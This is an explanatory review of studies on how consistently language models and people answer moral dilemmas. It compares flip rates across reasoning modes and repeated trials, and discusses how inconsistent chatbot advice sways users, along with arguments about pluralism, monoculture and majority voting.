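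A single sentence in a model's reasoning can have a large effect on its answer. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models what to deal with first when, for example, a healthy dog is standing in shallow water and an e-book reader falls in beside it. They inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning saying that people or animals take priority over property. Compared with a neutral sentence, this made four models 19 to 38 percentage points more likely to see to the person or animal first. A reminder of the physical facts moved the choice by at most about 5 points. When three Qwen models had written such a priority rule themselves, removing it lowered the share of answers that put the person or animal first by 10 to 15 points. Whether a model writes the rule is partly chance, which is one reason its answer changes when it is asked again.

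### Five models with thinking switched off and on

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* gave five models 100 scenarios, first with thinking off (or at its minimum, for Gemini) and then with it on. Fifteen are trolley problems, 25 are about values such as loyalty and fairness, and 10 are about current issues such as autonomous weapons. The other 50 come in pairs or sets of three that differ only in who is involved. Each model judged every scenario three times in each mode. The table shows how often the majority verdict changed between modes.

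| Model | Average length of reasoning (tokens) | Majority verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% |

The two models that reasoned longest changed most, but Gemini reasoned six times as long as GPT-5.5 and changed less.

Some of these changes are due to chance. Within a single mode, a model's three verdicts disagreed on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, which implies a pairwise flip rate of at most about 5%. If thinking had no effect, and a model gave one verdict with probability p and the other with probability q, then

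chance that two majorities of three differ = 2(pq)²(3 + 4pq).

The probability that a majority verdict changes by chance is at most two-thirds of the probability that three verdicts disagree. Chance alone would change at most about 5 of the 100 majority verdicts, and fewer unless verdicts were evenly split on every unsteady scenario. Thinking probably changed some verdicts in Qwen and DeepSeek, although their 95% confidence intervals reach down to 4% and 3%. The single changes in Claude and Gemini could easily be due to chance.

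Comparing the majorities does not show whether thinking made repeated answers agree more. The study's raw answers could, because each scenario has three pairs of instant answers, three pairs of thinking answers and nine mixed pairs. The difference between the flip rates of the instant pairs and the thinking pairs would give the effect of thinking on repeat flips. Subtracting the average of those two rates from the flip rate of the mixed pairs would give the extra flips that come from switching modes.

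But three answers per mode would give only a rough result. A flip rate of 4% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a study could miss even a halving of the rate. Detecting a shift on one scenario takes many more repeats. If thinking lowered the chance of a verdict from 90% to 70%, a researcher would need about 60 answers in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

In instant mode, the study's five models all gave the same majority verdict on 79 scenarios, such as diverting a runaway trolley to kill one worker instead of five. They disagreed on the other 21, which include animal research and consensual cannibalism. On these, an average of 5.4 of the 10 pairs of models agreed in instant mode, and 6.7 agreed with thinking. Agreement rose on ten scenarios and fell on four.

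Part of this rise would probably have occurred without thinking. The 21 scenarios were selected because their instant answers differed, and some of those differences were due to chance, so a second batch of instant answers would tend to agree more too. Similarly, agreement on the 79 unanimous scenarios could only fall, so it is unclear whether thinking caused the new disagreements on four of them. A second instant batch would provide a control.

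### Four answers at each level of effort

Li and colleagues tested this more directly by asking each of their 285 questions about people, animals and objects four times at every level of reasoning effort. In the main set, the person or animal faces little danger and the object is about to be damaged. Four human raters chose the object first every time, so these questions are closer to low-ambiguity dilemmas than to high-ambiguity ones. The table compares the lowest and highest effort settings.

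| Model | Person or animal first | Mixed answers in four runs |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 44% → 5% | 75% → 16% |
| dots3-note-prev | 32% → 18% | 70% → 39% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% → 28% | 69% → 46% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 18% → 6% | 38% → 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% → 7% | 35% → 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 17% → 5% | 35% → 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7% → 8% | 12% → 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% → 3% | 8% → 8% |

When a dilemma has two options, the pairwise flip rate (how often two runs give different answers) is between 50% and 57% of the share of dilemmas with mixed answers across four runs, which implies that MiniMax's flip rate fell from about 40% to between 8% and 9%. Six of the eight models became much steadier, mostly because they settled on the object.

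Reasoning changed GPT-5.6 Sol's answers without making them more consistent. With no reasoning, it put the person or animal first in all four answers to about 27% of the questions. At maximum effort, it did so for none of them. The share of questions with mixed answers was the same at both settings, though it rose to 13% at low effort.

Longer reasoning traces sometimes made answers less consistent. Li and colleagues chose eight scenes where models often put the person or animal first, and cut the reasoning short. Qwen3.5-27B gave four matching answers in four of the eight scenes with full traces, and in all eight with traces cut at 128 tokens. Other models did not follow this pattern, and eight scenes are too few to support a firm conclusion.

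### The trolley and the footbridge

The test with the most repetitions uses two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a bridge into the trolley's path. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* asked four OpenAI models 1,000 times whether to pull the lever and 1,000 times whether to push the person. The prompts named the dilemmas without describing them and asked for a yes or no. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer directly, while o3-mini and o3 reason first.

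The next table gives the results and two rates calculated from them. "Any change" is the chance that two responses fall into different columns. The flip rate covers only pairs where both responses are a clear yes or no.

| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | No clear answer | Any change | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 30.3% | 20.7% | 49.0% | 63% | 48% |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 99.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 2% | 1% |
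| Trolley, o3-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trolley, o3 | 87.2% | 0% | 12.8% | 22% | 0% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.1% | 96.1% | 3.8% | 8% | 0.2% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7.7% | 92.3% | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 3.4% | 8.1% | 88.5% | 21% | 42% |
| Footbridge, o3 | 10.2% | 37.1% | 52.7% | 57% | 34% |

On the trolley problem, the reasoning models never gave conflicting answers, while GPT-4o's clear answers split almost evenly between the two options. On the footbridge dilemma, GPT-4o gave the same answer almost every time, and the reasoning models were less consistent.

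Refusals complicate these results, so the study also tried prompts that describe the events in full and collected 100 answers to each from every model. With these prompts, GPT-4o always chose to pull the lever, and no model flipped on the trolley problem. On the footbridge dilemma, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini said no all 100 times, but o3-mini said yes 71 times and no 29 times, a flip rate of 42%. The larger o3 said yes 43 times, said no 27 times and refused 30 times, a flip rate of 48% among its clear answers.

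These results fit the idea that reasoning can make a model less likely to repeat its usual answer to a hard dilemma. They do not prove it, because the reasoning models were also trained differently from GPT-4o and the study did not compare the same model with and without reasoning. The contrast with GPT-4o also depends on the question. When asked whether pushing is morally permissible, o3 answered no 88 times and yes 9 times, a flip rate of 17%, while o3-mini was almost evenly split.

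GPT-4o-mini's consistent answers to the trolley problem may be weak evidence of its moral preferences. When the prompt was changed so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, the model still answered "yes" 91 times out of 100. Both reasoning models switched to "no", which kept their choice the same, apart from some unclear answers by o3.

Answers can also shift between sessions. GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time on March 5, 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, although the model version was the same. Within the first session, the share of yes answers stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter. A researcher who tested instant answers one week and reasoned answers the next could mistake such a shift for an effect of reasoning. Alternating the two modes within one session would avoid this.

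Reasoning does not always make answers stable in other settings either. The reasoning models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested on Reddit posts remained sensitive to the prompt's layout. Sauter and Schirmer found that reasoning barely changed two models' average choices on MoralChoice.

### Long answers and rankings of values

A model can also write at length in the answer itself, as chatbots usually do when asked for advice. Nair and Wang (2025) studied such answers in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, using DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday conflicts. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosing it reflects values such as honesty and courage, while staying silent reflects privacy and independence.

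Nair and Wang asked models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those they agreed with most. GPT-4o then matched each argument to values from a list of 301. Nair and Wang ranked values higher the earlier they first appeared in a response, averaged over all the responses.

To test consistency, the researchers sampled ten long responses at a temperature of 0.9 and compared the resulting value rankings in pairs using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. Models ranked values more consistently after instruction or preference training than before it. OLMo-7B was the least consistent. Rankings were also steadier on everyday dilemmas than on public issues such as crime and technology.

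A model's ranking of values can stay steady while its choices change, because the ranking averages over many dilemmas. Suppose a model takes the honest side with probability 0.7 in each of 200 dilemmas about honesty, and the loyal side with probability 0.5 in each of 200 others about loyalty. If asked everything twice, the model would change its choice in about 42% of the honesty dilemmas and 50% of the loyalty dilemmas. But each time, it would choose honesty in about 70% of the honesty dilemmas, give or take 3 points, and loyalty in about 50% of the loyalty dilemmas, give or take 4, so honesty would rank above loyalty in practically every round.

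The same averaging occurs in rankings based on short answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes one in which every choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the rejected one. Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess, then rank 16 values by their results across 3,000 dilemmas. On the usual Elo scale, a value that leads another by about 147 points wins 70% of their contests. That lead can stay the same from one round to the next while 42% of the individual contests change winner.

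The ranking of values can also change even if the model always recommends the same action. Many of the 301 values will have nearly equal scores, so small changes can reorder them. GPT-4o's labelling may add further variation. The weak correlation that Nair and Wang found between rankings from short and long answers is therefore not evidence that the models' choices flipped.

Their long responses could still yield a flip rate. The prompt asked for arguments supporting the preferred action first, so the opening argument indicates which action the model chose. For each dilemma, the share of response pairs whose opening arguments support opposite sides would estimate the pairwise flip rate for long answers.

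## How often people change their own answers, and whether a model should

Whether a flip rate of 5% or 30% is high depends partly on how often people change their own answers. Researchers measure this by giving people the same dilemmas again days or weeks later. People almost never change their answers on easy dilemmas, but on hard ones their two answers differ about one time in five. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a model should behave the same way.

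### The same kidney patients, up to 20 times

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports the test with the most repetitions. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session. In the second of the two studies, these pairs appeared twice per session, so one person could judge the same pair 20 times.

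Three of the six pairs were meant to be easy and three hard. In one hard pair, Patient A is underweight, would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent and has waited five years. Patient B is obese, would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours, but has no dependents and has waited three years.

Boerstler and colleagues report stability, which is 100% minus a person's minority share. In the second study, the 52 participants' average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on the easy pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% on the hard ones. The first study had 19 participants and used simpler patient descriptions. Stability on its hard pairs was higher, at 89.7% to 95.3%, but only one of those pairs really divided the participants.

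The paper also gives the standard deviation of stability between people, so the pairwise flip rate can be calculated as 2m(1−m) − 2V, where m is now the average minority share and V is its variance between people. For the least stable pair, m is 0.142 and the standard deviation is 0.141, so the rate is 24.4% − 4.0%, or 20.4%. Correcting for the limited number of answers per person gives rates of about 18% to 22% for the three hard pairs and 1% to 2% for the easy ones.

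Accidental selections explain little of this. Participants in the second study had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't explain it either, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair described above, these answers averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others.

A better explanation is that people change their answers when the choice is close. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then used those weights to score the patients. On the hard pairs, people were less stable when the two patients' scores were close (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43). Similarly, when a model has only a weak preference, the order of the options can decide its answer.

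### A larger sample and the trolley problem

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the kidney test with 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. The six repeated pairs were designed to vary in difficulty, from the easiest, where one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, to the hardest, where four features favoured each patient.

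On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time (the minority share), depending on the pair, and did so more often when there were more trade-offs. The pairwise rate also depends on how the changes were spread across people, which isn't known, so it can only be given as a range: 6% to 11% for the steadiest pair and 20% to 32% for the least steady. The true rates may be up to a fifth higher, because some participants judged each pair only six times.

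Keswani and colleagues argue that these changes are more than random noise because they were related to how difficult a person found the choice and how many features that person used. But random noise would also produce the first relationship, since a small disturbance reverses a close decision more easily than a clear one. Their evidence of change over time is stronger. Some people relied on fewer features in later sessions, which could mean that they were tired or had worked out what they cared about, but their choices alone cannot show which explanation is right.

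Philosophers' dilemmas give similar rates. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six cases in which killing one person would save five, and asked them again six to eight days later. Answers ran from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with the midpoint labelled "Neither". On average, 14% of people crossed the midpoint, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the case. This is already a pairwise flip rate, because it compares two answers from each person. About another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. Over the six cases, 54% of people reversed at least one judgment.

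Changing one's mind is not a fault if there is a good reason for it, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. Changes made for good reasons should last, but people who had reversed a judgment once had about five times the odds of reversing it again. This would happen if some people were torn almost evenly between the answers and chose partly by chance. People who said that thinking or discussion had changed their minds accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds.

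### People and models on one scale

The table compares these results with model results from earlier sections.

| Who answered | Dilemmas | Time between answers | Pairwise flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Boerstler and colleagues) | Easy kidney pairs | Up to two weeks | 1–2% |
| People (Boerstler and colleagues) | Hard kidney pairs | Up to two weeks | 18–22% |
| People (Keswani and colleagues) | Steadiest kidney pair | Up to two weeks | 6–11% |
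| People (Keswani and colleagues) | Least steady kidney pair | Up to two weeks | 20–32% |
| People (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong) | Killing one to save five | 6–8 days | 8–20% |
| Claude Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 (*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*) | Moral yes-or-no questions | Two to four weeks | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna (*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*) | Moral yes-or-no questions | 3–14 days | 14% |
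| Four models (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | Reddit conflicts | Not reported | 3–9% |

Many models are therefore at least as steady as people, though the dilemmas differ too much to rank models against people. The footbridge dilemma allows a closer comparison. About 10% of people reversed their judgment on it after a week. Among OpenAI's models given a full description of the same dilemma, GPT-4o never changed its answer, while o3-mini changed its answer 42% of the time and o3 48% of the time.

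Changes in how the dilemmas were presented and the time between sessions both raise the human flip rate. Boerstler and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the patients and their features, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names, to stop people from recognising the dilemmas. Some flips may come from these changes. A person may also have a different mood or opinion the following week.

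Memory lowers the rate at which people change their answers, because someone who recalls an earlier answer may repeat it. The samples probably also include too many people who answer consistently, because the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks or missed too many sessions. Keswani and colleagues began with 1,410 participants and analysed 404. All the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so doctors or kidney patients might answer differently.

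Boerstler et al. and Keswani et al. published their repeated pairs in full, so a researcher could easily run a fairer comparison by giving those pairs to a model 20 times with the layout shuffled in the same way.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models with people on tests of sexism, racism and morality. When the models took an alternate form of each test with reworded questions, most were about as consistent as people. They were much less consistent when the answer options appeared in reverse order.

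### Disagreement between people is something else

Papers often compare a model's uncertainty with human uncertainty, but the human figure usually measures how much people disagree with each other. In the hard kidney pair described above, participants chose Patient A 52.9% of the time and Patient B 47.1% of the time across all sessions. Two answers picked at random from this pool would differ 50% of the time, but two answers from the same person differed only about 20% of the time. The other 30 percentage points come from disagreement between people.

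Sauter and Schirmer, who found many strong leanings in models, also surveyed 132 people on 20 of their dilemmas. They pooled the answers into a single "survey respondent" and called a dilemma ambiguous for people if 40% to 60% of them chose to break the rule. They then checked whether each model's marginal action likelihood fell in the same range. This is a reasonable test of whether a model's leanings match public opinion. But each person saw only one version of each dilemma, so the survey doesn't measure how often people change their answers.

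The same caution applies to the pooled Moral Machine choices that Kwon and colleagues used when they suggested making models less confident. A model that matched the pooled answers for the kidney pair would change its answer two and a half times as often as the people who gave those answers.

The right human benchmark for a model's flip rate depends on the model's role. It is the 20% figure for a model that acts as a single adviser, and the 50% figure for one meant to simulate a survey of many people.

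### What contradictory advice does to users

Flips matter mainly if people follow a chatbot's moral advice. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times, each in a new conversation, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The questions differed in wording, so these may have been wording flips or repeat flips. The paper gives no rate.

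The researchers kept three answers arguing for the sacrifice and three against, and showed one to each participant, who then judged either the trolley problem or the footbridge dilemma. They recruited 1,851 US residents and analysed the 767 who later correctly identified both the adviser and the advice. On the footbridge dilemma, 63% of those who read ChatGPT's argument for the sacrifice thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25% of those who read an argument against it. The effect was similar when the text was attributed to an unnamed "moral advisor". Advice also changed judgments on the trolley problem.

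Most participants did not notice this influence. Eighty percent said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Yet the judgments participants said they would have made without it still differed according to the advice they had read.

In May 2023 the same researchers repeated the footbridge test with 1,269 people (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*). The figures were 70% and 27% when ChatGPT gave reasons, and 77% and 23% when the researchers deleted the reasons and left only the recommendation. That difference is not significant, so the quality of the argument seems to matter little. The researchers suggest that people welcome any advice that relieves them of a hard choice. By then ChatGPT had stopped taking a side on the trolley problem.

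Neither experiment included people who received no advice. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added such a group in Japan, with about 100 people per condition. Advice changed judgments on the trolley problem, where 50.5% of people who received no advice favoured pulling the lever. It had no significant effect on the footbridge dilemma. Groups of that size would almost certainly have revealed a difference as large as the American one, so the influence of advice on this dilemma probably depends on the population, the text or both.

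Even a low flip rate affects many people when a chatbot has many users. Suppose a million people ask about the footbridge, and the chatbot advises against pushing 90% of the time. About 100,000 of them will get advice to push. If they respond as the Americans did in 2022, about 38,000 more people will think it right to push than if everyone had been advised against it. If they respond as Ikeda's participants did, the increase could be close to zero.

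### The case for consistency

Krügel and colleagues call consistency "an uncontroversial ethical requirement" for an adviser. Two people who ask about the same dilemma involving a dying mother are equally entitled to good advice, and nothing about their situations justifies telling one to assist and the other to refuse.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, writing about people, also argue that someone can order pasta one day and pizza the next without a reason, but someone who condemns capital punishment on Monday and accepts it on Tuesday, having learned nothing new, invites criticism. Incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. So if a model refuses to assist 80% of the time and agrees 20% of the time, at least 20% of its answers must be wrong, whichever answer is right. This argument is weaker if some dilemmas have no single right answer, or if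 both actions are permissible.

Consistent answers are also not necessarily good. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used four chosen examples to make Gemma's verdicts more consistent, but the examples had side effects. The model declared 32 of 587 easy dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from 5 without the examples. When people asked for personal advice, it accepted their framing of the problem in 29% of cases, up from 5%. A developer who rewarded consistency alone could miss such changes.

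Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision is not a moral concern unless special circumstances apply. On this view, a person who receives the less common answer can complain if the answer is bad or harmful, but not merely because someone else received a different one. This view is easier to accept for advice about a quarrel than for the allocation of a kidney.

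### Ties and coin tosses

Some flips may reflect a real tie between the options. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) let people choose between two kidney patients or toss a coin. When one patient drank more than the other, most people preferred the coin. A survey that forced them to pick a patient would make them look biased against drinkers. The paper suggests that people may see a coin toss as the fair way to avoid an arbitrary decision. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients can pick different ones on different days and still follow a stable rule.

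They also give the reply that the patients care who is chosen, even if the person choosing is indifferent. A coin toss treats the patients fairly because both know they have an equal chance. A model with p = 0.8 gives one patient four times the chance of the other, and few people would call that a fair lottery. An even split doesn't prove that a model has found a tie either, since it may only reflect the order of the options.

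The philosopher Ruth Chang takes a stricter view of parity, her term for cases where neither option is better but the two are not equal either. As *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) describes it, Chang holds that picking arbitrarily between such options is never permissible in itself, and that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for human input. The paper disagrees that arbitrary picking is always wrong in hard choices, and objects that Chang does not say which kind of AI she means. A self-driving car with failed brakes cannot wait for instructions, while a chatbot can easily tell the user that the arguments seem evenly balanced.

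The option of openly tossing a coin weakens the defence of chatbots that flip between answers, because the toss would show the user that the choice was close. Users can't see this when a model recommends assisting in one conversation and refusing in the next, with a confident argument each time.

### Matching the spread of human opinion

Another defence of varied answers is that people disagree, and a model should reflect that. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines a distributionally pluralistic model as one that gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70% would refuse to help the dying mother and 30% would assist, such a model would refuse 70% of the time. Its pairwise flip rate would be 42%, even if none of those people would ever change their answer.

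This makes sense when a researcher uses the model to predict a survey. It is harder to defend when the model gives advice, because each user normally sees one answer and cannot tell that it represents 30% of opinion. The roadmap acknowledges that such randomness is undesirable when developers need tight control over a model's behaviour. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that researchers can only estimate the human frequencies the model is meant to match, and that the estimates depend on whom they ask.

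A model can represent disagreement without changing its answer when asked again. One way is to present several views in the same answer, which is called Overton pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found that after training to make them more helpful, Llama 2 models more often gave both sides on contested yes-or-no questions, and their repeated answers varied less. Another way is steerable pluralism, where the model follows a perspective that the user specifies. Users with different values would then get different advice, but each user could still get the same advice when asking again.

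Neither method settles what the model should do when someone asks for a recommendation without stating a perspective. The model can set out both sides fairly in every reply and still recommend a different choice each time.

### One answer for everyone

If a model never changes its answer to a dilemma, all users who ask about it get the same advice, even when the advice is bad. Researchers call it a monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a monoculture can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for each decision-maker alone.

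Creel and Hellman focus on the people affected. Suppose ten employers use the same hiring program, and it wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. Those applicants are shut out of all ten jobs. If the employers instead made independent errors at the same rate, all ten would reject only about one good applicant in ten million.

The argument applies less directly to moral advice, since a user does not need ten chatbots to approve. But shared errors can still do harm. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a model's usual answer to some dilemma is right. If the model always gives that answer, there is a 30% chance that all its users get bad advice. If it gives the usual answer only 90% of the time, the average share of bad advice rises from 30% to 34%, but the share can never exceed 90%. Flips reduce accuracy whenever the usual answer is more likely right than wrong, but they give some protection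 against everyone being wrong together.

Not everyone accepts that monoculture is bad. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines three objections to monoculture and warns against a quick analogy with farming, where a single disease can destroy a uniform crop. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) describes controlled variety as desirable where uniform outcomes are a greater worry than arbitrary ones. It also cites evidence that people strongly dislike deliberate randomness in automated decisions.

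Variety can also come from using different models. In the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, two models disagreed with each other about five times as often as one model disagreed with itself. A society that consults several chatbots would therefore hear a range of views even if no chatbot ever changed its answer, as long as the models do not all come to share the same preferences.

### What majority voting can fix

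A developer who wants fewer flips can have the model answer several times and return the most common choice. With five independent answers, the chance that the majority picks an action with probability p is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1−p) + 10p³(1−p)².

The table shows the effect on models with different leanings.

| p for one answer | p after five votes | Flip rate for one answer | Flip rate after five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
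| 0.90 | 0.99 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 32% | 11% |
| 0.55 | 0.59 | 49.5% | 48% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

In the example with a million users, where the model clearly favors one answer, voting would reduce the number who get the less common answer from 100,000 to about 8,600. But voting barely helps when the model is almost evenly split. Raising the probability of the more common answer from 0.55 to 0.94 would take about 245 votes. These close cases are also where a flip is easiest to defend as a tie.

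Voting can make wording flips more frequent. Suppose a model picks whichever option comes first 80% of the time. If it were asked once with the options in each order, it would recommend different actions 68% of the time. If it instead took the majority of five answers in each order, the first option would win 94% of the time, and the two results would differ 89% of the time. Splitting the votes equally between the two orders cancels this bias. The model may then turn out to have no preference between the actions, in which case more votes will not produce one.
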